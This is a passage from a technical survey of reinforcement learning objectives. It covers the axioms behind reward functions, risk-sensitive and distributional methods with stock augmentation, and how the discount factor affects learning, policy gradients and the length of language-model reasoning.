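Bowling and colleagues, who found both violations in this type of problem, defend independence with sequential consistency, a weaker principle that follows from it. Under this principle, the better way to continue after some history does not change when that history becomes certain. The animal violates this principle. Before it knows the weather, its best plan is to forage boldly if there is no storm. Once it sees a clear sky, bold foraging has a risk of 4%, so it should forage cautiously. It could stick to the plan anyway, but its behaviour would then depend on a storm that did not happen.

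Hamidi and Deacon also claim more than their biological premise supports. They appeal to lethal limits on variables such as body temperature. These limits apply to what actually happens, and a Markov decision process can represent them by making death a final state with no further rewards. The independence axiom fails only if the limit applies to a probability or an average.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) keeps the independence axiom for chance events but drops it for the agent's own choices. Applying the axiom to choices causes a problem for agents that get a bonus for the entropy of their choices, like those that Cao and colleagues study. If the bonus equals the entropy, such an agent values a free choice among three options worth 10 each at 10 + ln 3, or about 11.10. If the environment picked one of the options at random, the agent would value that lottery at 10.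 This difference violates independence if a choice is treated as just another lottery.

Pitis therefore applies independence only to lotteries that the environment runs over deterministic plans. Separate axioms about choice then lead to noisily rational behaviour and the entropy bonus, which he interprets as the value of being able to choose. Under one of these axioms, the relative probability of two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. This gives odd results when actions are near-duplicates. For example, listing one of the three options twice would raise the value to 10 + ln 4, or about 11.39, although the agent gains nothing. Pitis accepts that the axiom is appropriate only when actions are independent.

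### Continuity and absolute priorities

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. People who put safety before everything else reject it, and so does a designer who ranks policies by gain and uses bias only to break ties. Suppose policy A has a gain of 2, policies B and C each have a gain of 1, and B has a higher bias than C. Continuity requires that some lottery between A and C be exactly as good as B. But the designer prefers the lottery to B if it includes any chance of A, and prefers B if it doesn't.

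The usual reply is that few people accept such priorities when the probabilities are small. Someone for whom safety always comes first would have to refuse any convenience that adds a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. In a random environment, two policies almost never have exactly the same risk, so the second priority would hardly ever affect the choice. Designers can instead give safety a large weight, which satisfies continuity. If they do want an absolute priority, they can use Melvin Hausner's 1953 theory, which shows that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions.

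### The timing of uncertainty and the influence of the past

The notation in all three derivations also treats a coin toss before a step and a coin toss after it as the same lottery if the results take effect at the same time. This premise is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation. Economists have studied people who care about the difference. For example, one patient may want a medical test result now, even though no treatment is available, while another may prefer not to know.

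If knowing early is useful, the axioms can account for it, because the patient can follow a policy that uses the result. If waiting is unpleasant in itself, the designer can attach a reward to the patient's knowledge, but the state then has to describe what the patient knows as well as the world around them.

The dinner example illustrates an objection to additivity, which is that events in a sequence can complement or spoil each other. A multiplier lets the starter change how much dessert matters, but not which dessert is better. Someone who prefers fruit after a rich starter and cake after soup also violates memorylessness.

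Such a person can still be consistent over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps dynamic consistency but lets the ranking at each date depend on a summary of the past. Each step updates this summary with what the agent consumed and which random event occurred. Keeping the summary resembles adding memory to the state. The diner can foresee at the start of the meal that the rich starter will make fruit the better dessert, and can plan for it.

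Pitis cites a 2002 review of research on human time preference, which concluded that the standard model of adding up discounted utilities "has little empirical support". He does not regard this as an objection to his axioms, because they describe rational preferences and people are often irrational. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish a person's goals from how they pursue them. This reasoning defends the axioms as a standard of rationality, but it is less helpful to a designer who infers a reward from what people do or say.

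### Rewards as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, because a different choice of zero and unit gives different numbers for the same preferences. In their account, the rules for adding up rewards are the grammar, and the meaning is a ranking of policies. Two different reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking.

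On this view, whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what a goal specifies. If the goal is only to follow one deterministic policy, a suitable Markov reward always exists and the extra axioms are unnecessary. If the goal also ranks all the other policies, it has to satisfy the axioms.

Abel and Ho say that potential-based shaping preserves meaning because it preserves optimal behaviour. By that standard, the fixed-γ rewards in the cliff example capture the preferences perfectly, even though they do not rank all policies as those preferences do.

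Abel and Ho also compare notations by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. They list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, although Subramani and colleagues found that average reward cannot express a preference about the first few steps alone.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan advise designers to learn what the five axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, though they do not recommend giving up rewards. Preferences are one alternative, but they have their own drawbacks. Abel and Ho observe that research on preferences has largely neglected how long a description of them would be and how hard it would be to compute with.

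## Risk and the distribution of returns

Even when preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility of a course of events need not equal its return. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step for certain, and another starts with a coin toss that fixes its reward at 0 or 2 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the first policy has a return of 10. The second has a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its value is also 10. Expected return therefore does not distinguish the safe policy from one with an even chance of earning nothing.

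A designer who wants the agent to avoid the gamble can apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each step's reward or to the whole return.

### Caution about steps and caution about totals

Replacing the reward r at each step with √r separates the steady policy, whose value stays at 10, from the single toss, whose value falls to 7.07. Two more policies reveal a problem with this method. One tosses a fresh coin at every step for 0 or 2, and the other alternates between 2 and 0 with no randomness.

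| Policy | Return | Value with √r as reward | Expected square root of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |
| One toss, then 0 or 2 forever | 0 or 20 | 7.07 | 2.24 |
| A fresh toss at every step | 10 on average, usually within a few units | 7.07 | 3.14 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 10.53 | 7.44 | 3.24 |

The single toss and the fresh tosses have the same value if the reward is √r or any other function of the step's reward r. Both policies earn 0 or 2 with equal probability at every step, and the expected sum depends only on those probabilities. But the fresh tosses are much less risky, because high and low rewards largely cancel out over many steps.

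The alternating policy fares even worse. It has no risk and the highest guaranteed return in the table, yet it scores below the steady policy because a concave reward penalizes unevenness over time. That penalty suits someone who has to buy food at every step, but not someone who cares about the total.

The last column ranks the policies the way a cautious person who cares about the total would. However, Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward generally cannot express a curved function of the whole return, so the designer needs a different method.

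### The return distribution

The return distribution of a policy gives the probability of each possible return from a given state and first action. If Z(s, a) is the random return, it satisfies

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′)

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the policy's next action, all of which may be random. To find the distribution for one state and action, we mix the distributions for the possible next steps according to their probabilities, multiply every outcome by γ and add the reward. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

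With fresh tosses and γ = 0.5, the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4. This can be checked by halving such a return, which makes it uniform between 0 and 2, and then adding 0 or 2 with equal probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 4 again.

Most return distributions have no such simple description, and the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so an algorithm has to store a summary. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) study which summaries an algorithm can update exactly without keeping the rest of the distribution. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at the next step, together with the reward and γ, always determine its current values.

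The mean is Bellman closed on its own. The average squared return is not, but the two together are. If a step has a fixed reward r and Z′ is the return from the next step on, then

E[(r + γZ′)²] = r² + 2γr E[Z′] + γ² E[Z′²]

The right-hand side depends on Z′ only through its mean and average square, so an algorithm can calculate the variance too. For the fresh tosses at γ = 0.9, the variance V satisfies V = 1 + 0.81V, so V ≈ 5.26, compared with 100 for the single toss. An algorithm can calculate the averages of higher powers in the same way, as long as it also keeps the averages of all the lower ones.

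The median return from a state cannot be calculated from just the transition probabilities and the median returns of the possible next states. Suppose the next state is X with probability 40% and Y with probability 60%, and their median returns are 4 and 10. If both returns are certain, the overall median is 10. But if Y instead gives 0 with probability 40% and 10 otherwise, the overall return is 0 with probability 24%, 4 with probability 40% and 10 with probability 36%. The overall median is then 4, even though the transition probabilities and the medians of X and Y are the same as before.

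Rowland and colleagues prove that, within a wide class of statistics for discounted returns, moments (the averages of powers of the return) are essentially the only ones an algorithm can learn exactly in this way. Successful algorithms nevertheless store a finite set of quantiles, such as the median and the quartiles, and treat them as equally likely returns at the next update. This approximation does not work for every statistic. When Rowland and colleagues did the same with expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median, the learned distribution collapsed to a single point. They fixed this by constructing, before each update, a distribution that has the stored expectiles. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this step takes a lot of computation, and that some newer methods avoid it by storing samples of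 returns instead.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give an upper limit on the error from storing a return distribution as N quantiles. Over H steps, with rewards that vary by at most Δ, the average distance between the true and estimated distributions is at most H²Δ/(2N). For 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 quantiles, this limit is 2.45. In a test with these settings, the actual error was about half that.

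### Why exponential utility is special

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than choosing one. Marthe and colleagues ask which functions of the return distribution ordinary dynamic programming can optimise exactly. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state without knowing how the agent got there. For a fixed number of steps without discounting, they find that this works only if the function meets two requirements. The first is essentially the independence axiom, which leaves only expected utilities if the function is continuous. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a preference, because the agent may already have earned that amount.

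The square root violates the second requirement, as it did for the person who refused an even chance of 11 or nothing but accepted it after collecting 100. To find out which utilities satisfy it, suppose f is a smooth, increasing utility function. If earlier earnings of c don't change any preference, f(x + c) and f(x) represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their zero and unit:

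f(x + c) = a(c) f(x) + b(c)

Differentiating with respect to x gives

f′(x + c) = a(c) f′(x)

Increasing the return by c therefore multiplies the slope of f by the same factor everywhere. Only slopes of the form k exp(λx) have this property. If λ is 0, f is linear and the agent maximizes the expected return. Otherwise f is exponential, with a negative λ for an agent that avoids risk and a positive λ for one that seeks it.

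An agent with exponential utility values a random total Z at

(1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

which is the guaranteed total that would be equally good. With λ = −0.1 and ten steps, a reward of 1 per step is worth 10, fresh tosses are worth 9.50 and a single toss is worth only 5.66. If the agent had already earned 100, each figure would rise by exactly 100. The corresponding Bellman equation, for rewards that are fixed given the state and action, is

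Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a constant discount factor. For a negative λ, let u = 1 − exp(λZ). Putting a step with reward r in front of a course of events then gives

u(new) = (1 − exp(λr)) + exp(λr) u(old)

This is a Markov reward with a discount that varies by step, which the axioms of Bowling and colleagues allow when r is not negative. With λ = −0.1, a reward of 1 becomes a reward of 0.095 and a discount of 0.905.

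The result does not hold under ordinary discounting. After t steps, a further return of Z adds only γᵗZ to the total, so the agent should evaluate Z using λγᵗ instead of λ. At γ = 0.9, a λ of −0.1 shrinks to about −0.01 after 22 steps, and the agent may accept a gamble that it would have refused at the start. The best policy therefore depends on time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) looks for the best policy among those that do not depend on time, and its literature review found no earlier dynamic-programming method for this problem.

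Storing the entire return distribution for every state does not enlarge the class of goals that dynamic programming can optimise. Optimising most risk-sensitive goals requires knowing how much the agent has already earned, and the distribution describes only future rewards.

### Adding past reward to the state

Suppose an agent has three steps to earn a total of at least 10. At each step it can play safe and earn 3, or gamble and earn 5 or 0 with equal probability. Playing safe has the higher average, but three safe steps earn only 9. If the state includes the total so far, we can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step.

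At the last step, the agent certainly succeeds if it needs at most 3, and succeeds half of the time if it needs 4 or 5. With two steps left and a total of 5, two safe steps are enough. If the total is 0, the agent needs two bold successes, which have a probability of 1/4. Playing boldly at the first step therefore succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. Playing safe first would leave the agent needing 7 in two steps, which it can reach with probability at most 1/2.

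| Step | Total so far | Best action | Chance of reaching 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bold | 5/8 |
| 2 | 5 | Safe | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Bold | 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | Safe | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | Bold | 1/2 |

At the second step, the right action depends on the total so far. A policy that depends only on the step number succeeds at most half of the time, for example by playing boldly once and safely twice. The plan most likely to succeed has an average return of 8, less than the 9 from always playing safe, so an agent that maximizes expected return would never choose it.

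Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea into a general method. They call the added number the agent's stock. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and changes with each reward:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ)/γ

For the three-step goal, γ is 1, c₀ is −10, and the agent succeeds if its final stock is at least 0. With discounting, dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as the remaining return, because cₜ + Gₜ equals (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ.

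The method also stores return distributions, and at each step it picks the action that gives the best distribution of stock plus remaining return. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy over a limited number of steps if the goal meets two conditions. First, if one set of returns is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good from a random starting point. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. For discounted tasks without a time limit, they also require that the score change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. The method then comes as close to the optimum as desired.

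In the following table, x is the initial stock plus the return.

| Goal | Score to average | Where the method has a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | x | Limited steps, or discounting without a time limit |
| Return close to a target | −\|x\| | The same |
| Smallest expected shortfall below a target | x if negative, otherwise 0 | The same |
| Return above a target | 1 if x is positive, otherwise 0 | Limited steps |
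| Smallest squared distance from a target | −x² | Limited steps |
| Return above a target by a fixed margin | 1 if x exceeds the margin, otherwise 0 | Limited steps without discounting |

The third condition excludes goals whose score jumps suddenly, because an agent with such a goal can end up delaying forever. Suppose an agent's goal is a discounted return above 0, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and earn nothing. Waiting one more step never lowers its chance of success, because it can still take the reward afterwards. Both actions therefore always look equally good, and an agent that breaks ties by waiting never takes the reward. Whether the third condition is necessary remains an open question.

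For most of these goals, the designer could instead write an ordinary Markov reward for the larger state. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the change in score that it causes. Some goals cannot be expressed by any such reward. For example, a designer may accept only policies that are certain to avoid a negative total and consider all others equally bad. This preference violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the new method can still optimise for it over a limited number of undiscounted steps.

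Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the method with a neural network on 4 × 4 grids. In the first test, the agent earned 2 per step in one corner and lost 1 per step in another, and had to produce a target return at γ = 0.997. The same trained agent handled every target, with only the initial stock changed. For targets of 7, 3 and −8, its average returns were 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87.

In a harder test, the agent had to reach a minimum total reward in as few steps as possible. For minimums of 1, 2 and 3, an optimal policy needs at most 8, 9 and 10 steps. The agent took 11.6, 11.0 and 10.8 on average, because it stayed too long in the rewarding corner. The guarantees apply to exact calculation, not to a neural network's estimates.

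### A plan that the agent later rejects

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The CVaR at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. At τ = 100% it equals the expected return, and lowering τ makes it a more risk-averse measure.

Suppose an agent maximizes CVaR at τ = 50%. With probability 1/2 it receives 20 and the task ends. Otherwise it chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Before the agent knows whether it will get the 20, the worst half of cases is exactly those where it has to choose. The gamble averages 5 in these cases, so the agent plans to gamble.

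If the agent doesn't get the 20, it reaches the choice. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes now gives a return of 0, while the safe option still gives 4. An agent that recalculates its CVaR at this point abandons the plan and takes the 4. It switches because "the worst half" now refers to half of a smaller set of cases, not because of discounting.

Adding stock makes the agent keep to its plan. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the technique in 2011 for this purpose, using the fact that CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

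b − (1/τ) E[max(b − G, 0)]

The expectation is the average shortfall below b. For the gamble, b = 10 gives 10 − 2 × (¼ × 10) = 5, its CVaR before the first draw. The agent therefore starts with a stock of −10 and tries to keep its expected shortfall small. At the later choice, the expected shortfall is 5 for the gamble and 6 for the safe option, so the agent gambles as planned.

This works like Strotz's precommitment, because the threshold stays at the value first calculated. The disagreement between the two points in time remains. Someone who cares about the CVaR of the outcomes that are still possible would want to reset the threshold to 4 at the later choice, and the agent would then take the safe option.

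The designer must also find the right threshold. Ávila Pires and colleagues search a grid of possible initial stocks and prove that a fine enough grid gives a nearly optimal CVaR, but the range to search depends on the problem. In their experiment, the agent chose between a safe reward and a route that was better on average but could incur losses. The same trained network mostly took the safe reward at low τ and took the risky route more often as τ increased.

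In some episodes, however, the agent earned nothing, which was worse than the safe reward. Estimation errors had made all its actions look equally good, so it moved at random while repeated division by γ made its stock more negative. At γ = 0.9, a stock of −1 grows to about −37,600 after 100 steps without reward. Eventually no possible return could make up the deficit, and the agent had no reason to prefer one action over another.

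Even without such failures, the larger state makes learning harder. Stock can take any real value, so an agent that could otherwise learn a single action for each state has to learn how the best action varies with its past earnings. Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to train the agent from many different initial stocks, including some it might never need for the designer's goal.

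## The discount used in learning and the objective used in judging

Designers often train an agent with a discount factor γ below 1 and then judge it by its undiscounted reward. For example, an agent may learn a video game with γ = 0.99 while its designers report its total score per game. Here γ is a tool for learning and not part of the goal, but it can still change which policy the agent learns.

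On the round trip at γ = 0.5, the home state's value is 2 for the short trips and 1.14 for the long ones, so an agent that learns with this discount factor takes the short trips. A designer who judges by reward per step would prefer the long trips, which earn 4/3 per step instead of 1. But one way of combining the same discounted values always gives the same ranking as reward per step.

### Averaging over the states a policy visits

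Let d(s) be the long-run share of time a policy spends in state s, r(s) its expected reward there, and p(s′ | s) the probability that it moves from s to s′. The Bellman equation for this policy is V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) V(s′). Multiplying both sides by d(s) and summing over all states gives

Σₛ d(s) V(s) = Σₛ d(s) r(s) + γ Σₛ′ [Σₛ d(s) p(s′ | s)] V(s′)

The first sum on the right is the gain g. The square bracket is the share of steps that lead into s′. In the long run the agent enters a state as often as it is there, so the bracket equals d(s′), and the last term is γ times the left-hand side. Therefore

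Σₛ d(s) V(s) = g/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so γ doesn't affect the ranking. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, credit this identity to a 1994 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues and to Sutton and Barto's textbook. They add that it holds for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights don't meet this condition because their sum is infinite.

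At γ = 0.5, the values under "always long" are 1.14 at home, 2.29 in the first middle state and 4.57 in the second. The agent spends a third of its time in each, so the average is 2.67, which is 4/3 divided by 0.5. Under "always short" the agent is always at home, so the value there and the average are both 2. "Always long" therefore has a lower value at home but a higher average, because it takes the agent through the middle states, where values are higher.

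Q-learning and similar algorithms compare the actions available in one state at a time instead of using this average, so at γ = 0.5 they choose the short trip. Naik and colleagues point out that, for such algorithms, changing γ changes the problem the agent solves. An algorithm that maximized the average would choose the long trips at every γ, and γ would only affect how it learned.

### Does discounted control have an objective?

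Under discounted return, a policy is optimal if it has the highest value in every state. Naik and colleagues argue that this definition fails in continuing tasks, which never end or restart, when the agent has to use function approximation. The agent can then represent only some policies, and there may not be one among them that is best in every state.

Take the hospital robot again, which a coin toss sends down corridor A or corridor B at every step. Suppose its camera can't tell the corridors apart, so it has to follow the same rule in both. Keeping left earns 1 in A and nothing in B, while keeping right earns 1.2 in B and nothing in A. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

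| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

Each policy is better in one corridor and worse in the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a higher probability of keeping left always raises the value in A and lowers it in B. The best policy everywhere is to keep left in A and right in B, but this robot can't represent it because it can't see which corridor it is in. The average reward still ranks the two policies.

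One can rank policies by their expected discounted return from a fixed starting distribution. This gives each policy a single number, so there is a best representable policy, at least if there are finitely many to choose from. Abel and colleagues, among others, compare policies this way.

Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it gives too much importance to the early part of an agent's life. A long-lived agent may never return to its starting states or similar ones. If the robot always starts in A, for example, the discounted return favours keeping left, by 5.5 to 5.4. The robot then earns 1 on its first step but averages 0.1 less than it could on every later step. Any other fixed weights on the states would have to come from somewhere else, because neither the environment nor the reward supplies them. If the weights are instead how often the policy visits each state in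 the long run, the objective is again the average reward.

Their answer shows that the discounted return from the start can be the wrong objective, but not that there is no objective. The paper's title is therefore true only under the definition that requires a policy to be best in every state. Some tasks also justify the weight this return gives to the starting states. If γ is the actual probability that a robot survives each step, and the hospital puts a new robot in corridor A whenever one breaks down, the discounted return from A equals each robot's expected total reward.

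Raising γ above the Blackwell threshold doesn't solve the problem in practice, because the threshold is unknown and, as Naik and colleagues note, most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

### The missing factor in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly. They estimate the gradient of an objective, which is the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest, and take a small step that way. For the discounted return from the start, the gradient is

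E[Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q is the discounted action value, and ψ(s, a) is the gradient of log π(a | s), the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The factor γᵗ gives little weight to decisions late in an episode. At γ = 0.99, the decision at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007. Most programs omit this factor but keep the discounting inside Q.

Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, the agent first chooses whether to continue or end the episode with no reward. It continues with probability p₁, and then either takes a reward of 1, with probability p₂, or ends the episode with no reward. Each probability is controlled by its own parameter, and p₁′ and p₂′ are their derivatives with respect to those parameters. The undiscounted objective is p₁p₂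 and the discounted one is γp₁p₂.

| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted gradient | p₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |
| Discounted gradient | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| Usual update | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

In a gradient, the first component must change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second component changes with the first parameter. For the usual update, these rates are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update cannot be the gradient of any objective.

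The flaw does no harm in this example, because both components still push towards the reward. Nota and Thomas give another in which it is disastrous. There, γ is 0, and the agent has a single parameter, so it must use the same action probabilities in every state. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. Action 1 is better by both the discounted measure, which counts only the first reward, and the undiscounted total, which is 99 for action 1 and −99 for action 2.

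At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts for each decision. Action 1 earns 2 more than action 2 in the first decision, and action 2 earns 4 more than action 1 in the second. The correct discounted gradient gives the second decision no weight, but the usual update weights both equally, so every training step makes action 2 more likely. The policy approaches the worst possible one by both measures. Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. Sharing parameters between states is also normal, since every neural network does it.

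The cause is the same as in the averaging identity. The usual update sums the gradients of the state values, weighted by visits, but ignores how changing the policy changes the visits. On the round trip at γ = 0.5, it therefore pushes the agent towards short trips, although long trips would raise the average by moving the agent into states with higher values.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms. All eight algorithms leave out the factor, but only one paper mentions this, and two make false claims about the gradient. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem covers only the basic update and doesn't automatically apply to complete algorithms such as PPO, which modify the update in other ways. They consider it an open question why these algorithms work well in practice.

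*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests treating the usual update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. The table fits this view, since the two differ only in the first component, where the reward is one step away. On this view, designers accept some bias because a lower γ makes the estimate less noisy.

### Why a low discount factor can help learning

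If the rewards at different steps are independent, each with variance 1, the return has variance 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Detecting a difference of a given size between two actions therefore takes nearly ten times as many sampled returns at γ = 0.99.

A low γ can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the environment. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that a shorter planning horizon can only make the policy worse when the model is exact, but can make it better when the agent has estimated the model from data. They use learning theory to explain this as a form of overfitting. With a long horizon, planning can produce many different policies depending on the estimated transitions, so the chosen policy can fit errors in the estimate. At γ = 0, the policy doesn't depend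 on the transitions, so errors in them have no effect.

Suppose the payment of 4 at the end of the long trip arrives only half the time. The long trips then average 2/3 per step, and the short trips are better at every discount factor. If the agent tries the long trip once and receives the payment, the payment looks certain in its model. The agent then wrongly chooses the long trips if it plans with γ = 0.9, but correctly chooses the short ones if it plans with γ = 0.5. If the payment really were certain, choosing the short trips would be the mistake. Here, a low γ gives less weight to all delayed rewards, whether or not they are reliable, which helps when the agent has little data and hurts once it has plenty.

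### Shortening the horizon without lowering γ

More recent work separates the difficulty of learning over long horizons from the choice of γ. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They used four very hard simulated robotics tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images.

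None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% success as the data grew. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them.

Park and colleagues blame the way errors build up in temporal-difference learning. This method moves the estimate for one state towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state, so an error in a late state passes back through every earlier one. To test this explanation, they built a combination-lock environment with a row of H states and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end.

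They compared ordinary one-step updates with updates that add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate:

V(sₜ) ← rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₆₃ + V(sₜ₊₆₄)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the goal needs about 4,096 one-step updates to reach the start, but only 64 multi-step updates. As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step method's performance fell faster than the multi-step method's. Both methods used a discount factor of 1 and were therefore learning the same values, so the difference can't come from what the agent was trying to achieve.

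Lowering γ would also have limited the build-up of errors, but it would have reduced the value of reaching a distant goal to almost nothing. Multi-step updates shorten the chain of estimates without discounting the goal more heavily. However, they depend on how the recorded agent acted, because its actions produced the 64 recorded rewards. If it acted badly in those steps, the sum of the rewards is lower than what a better agent could obtain.

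Park and colleagues found that multi-step updates also substantially improved results on the robotics tasks. Their method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both choosing actions and estimating values, and it generally performed best among the methods they compared. They deliberately used idealized conditions with nearly unlimited data, so the experiments don't show how much horizon reduction helps when data are scarce or the agent must learn from images.

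### Discounting the reasoning of language models

Sometimes a designer does want a mild preference for speed. Language models that reason before answering often produce far more text than they need, which makes them slow and expensive. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to shorten this reasoning. Each token (a word or part of a word) is one step, and a program checks the final answer. The reward for a whole response is

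γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a formatting reward

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the formatting don't count towards K. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The theory uses Blackwell optimality. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and a successful response takes L steps on average, its discounted return is approximately

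p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, a difference in p outweighs any difference in L, so L matters only between policies with equal p. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. This holds even if the model can represent only a limited set of policies. If γ is too low, a shorter but less reliable policy can have a higher return. For example, a policy that always succeeds in three steps has a return of γ², while one that succeeds 80% of the time in two steps has a return of 0.8γ, which is higher when γ is below 0.8.

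The experiments compared training with and without discounting. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solves with its first answer, and length is the average number of tokens in a response.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
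| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

Discounting also shortened the responses of a fourth model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, by 14% to 22% on the last four benchmarks. Its accuracy changed by less than one point on three of them and rose from 50% to 59.5% on AMC 2023.

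Responses became shorter in every comparison, and accuracy never fell by much. The large gains in accuracy are weaker evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement on it amounts to fewer than two problems. The researchers chose the γ that gave the shortest responses among runs that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. When a comparison would otherwise have been unfair, they also adjusted the number of generated responses so that both methods used similar amounts of text. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for these fairly small models, but they don't show that any γ close to 1 will work.

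In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1 − γ was at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the reward for a correct answer by at most 0.05%. Responses still became shorter as γ fell, and accuracy sometimes suffered. Ayoub and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to discounting too aggressively. But by their formula, saving 1,536 tokens, the longest response allowed, is worth less than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, so under this objective, shorter responses can't make up for a noticeable loss.

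The training algorithm is a more likely cause. It compares each response with others to the same question and usually rescales the differences. When all the responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and rescaling can turn a very small difference into a strong push towards shorter responses.

### Learning the average reward directly

An agent can also do without γ and learn the gain and the relative values of states together. The first reinforcement learning algorithm for this dates from 1993. In a version that Yi Wan and colleagues published in 2021, the agent keeps an estimate ĝ of the gain and calculates after every step

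δ = r − ĝ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It then moves both Q(s, a) and ĝ a little in the direction of δ. If ĝ is too low, δ tends to be positive, which raises ĝ. Once the estimates are exact, choosing the action with the highest Q maximizes the average reward, so this rule selects the long trips in the round-trip example without needing a high enough γ.

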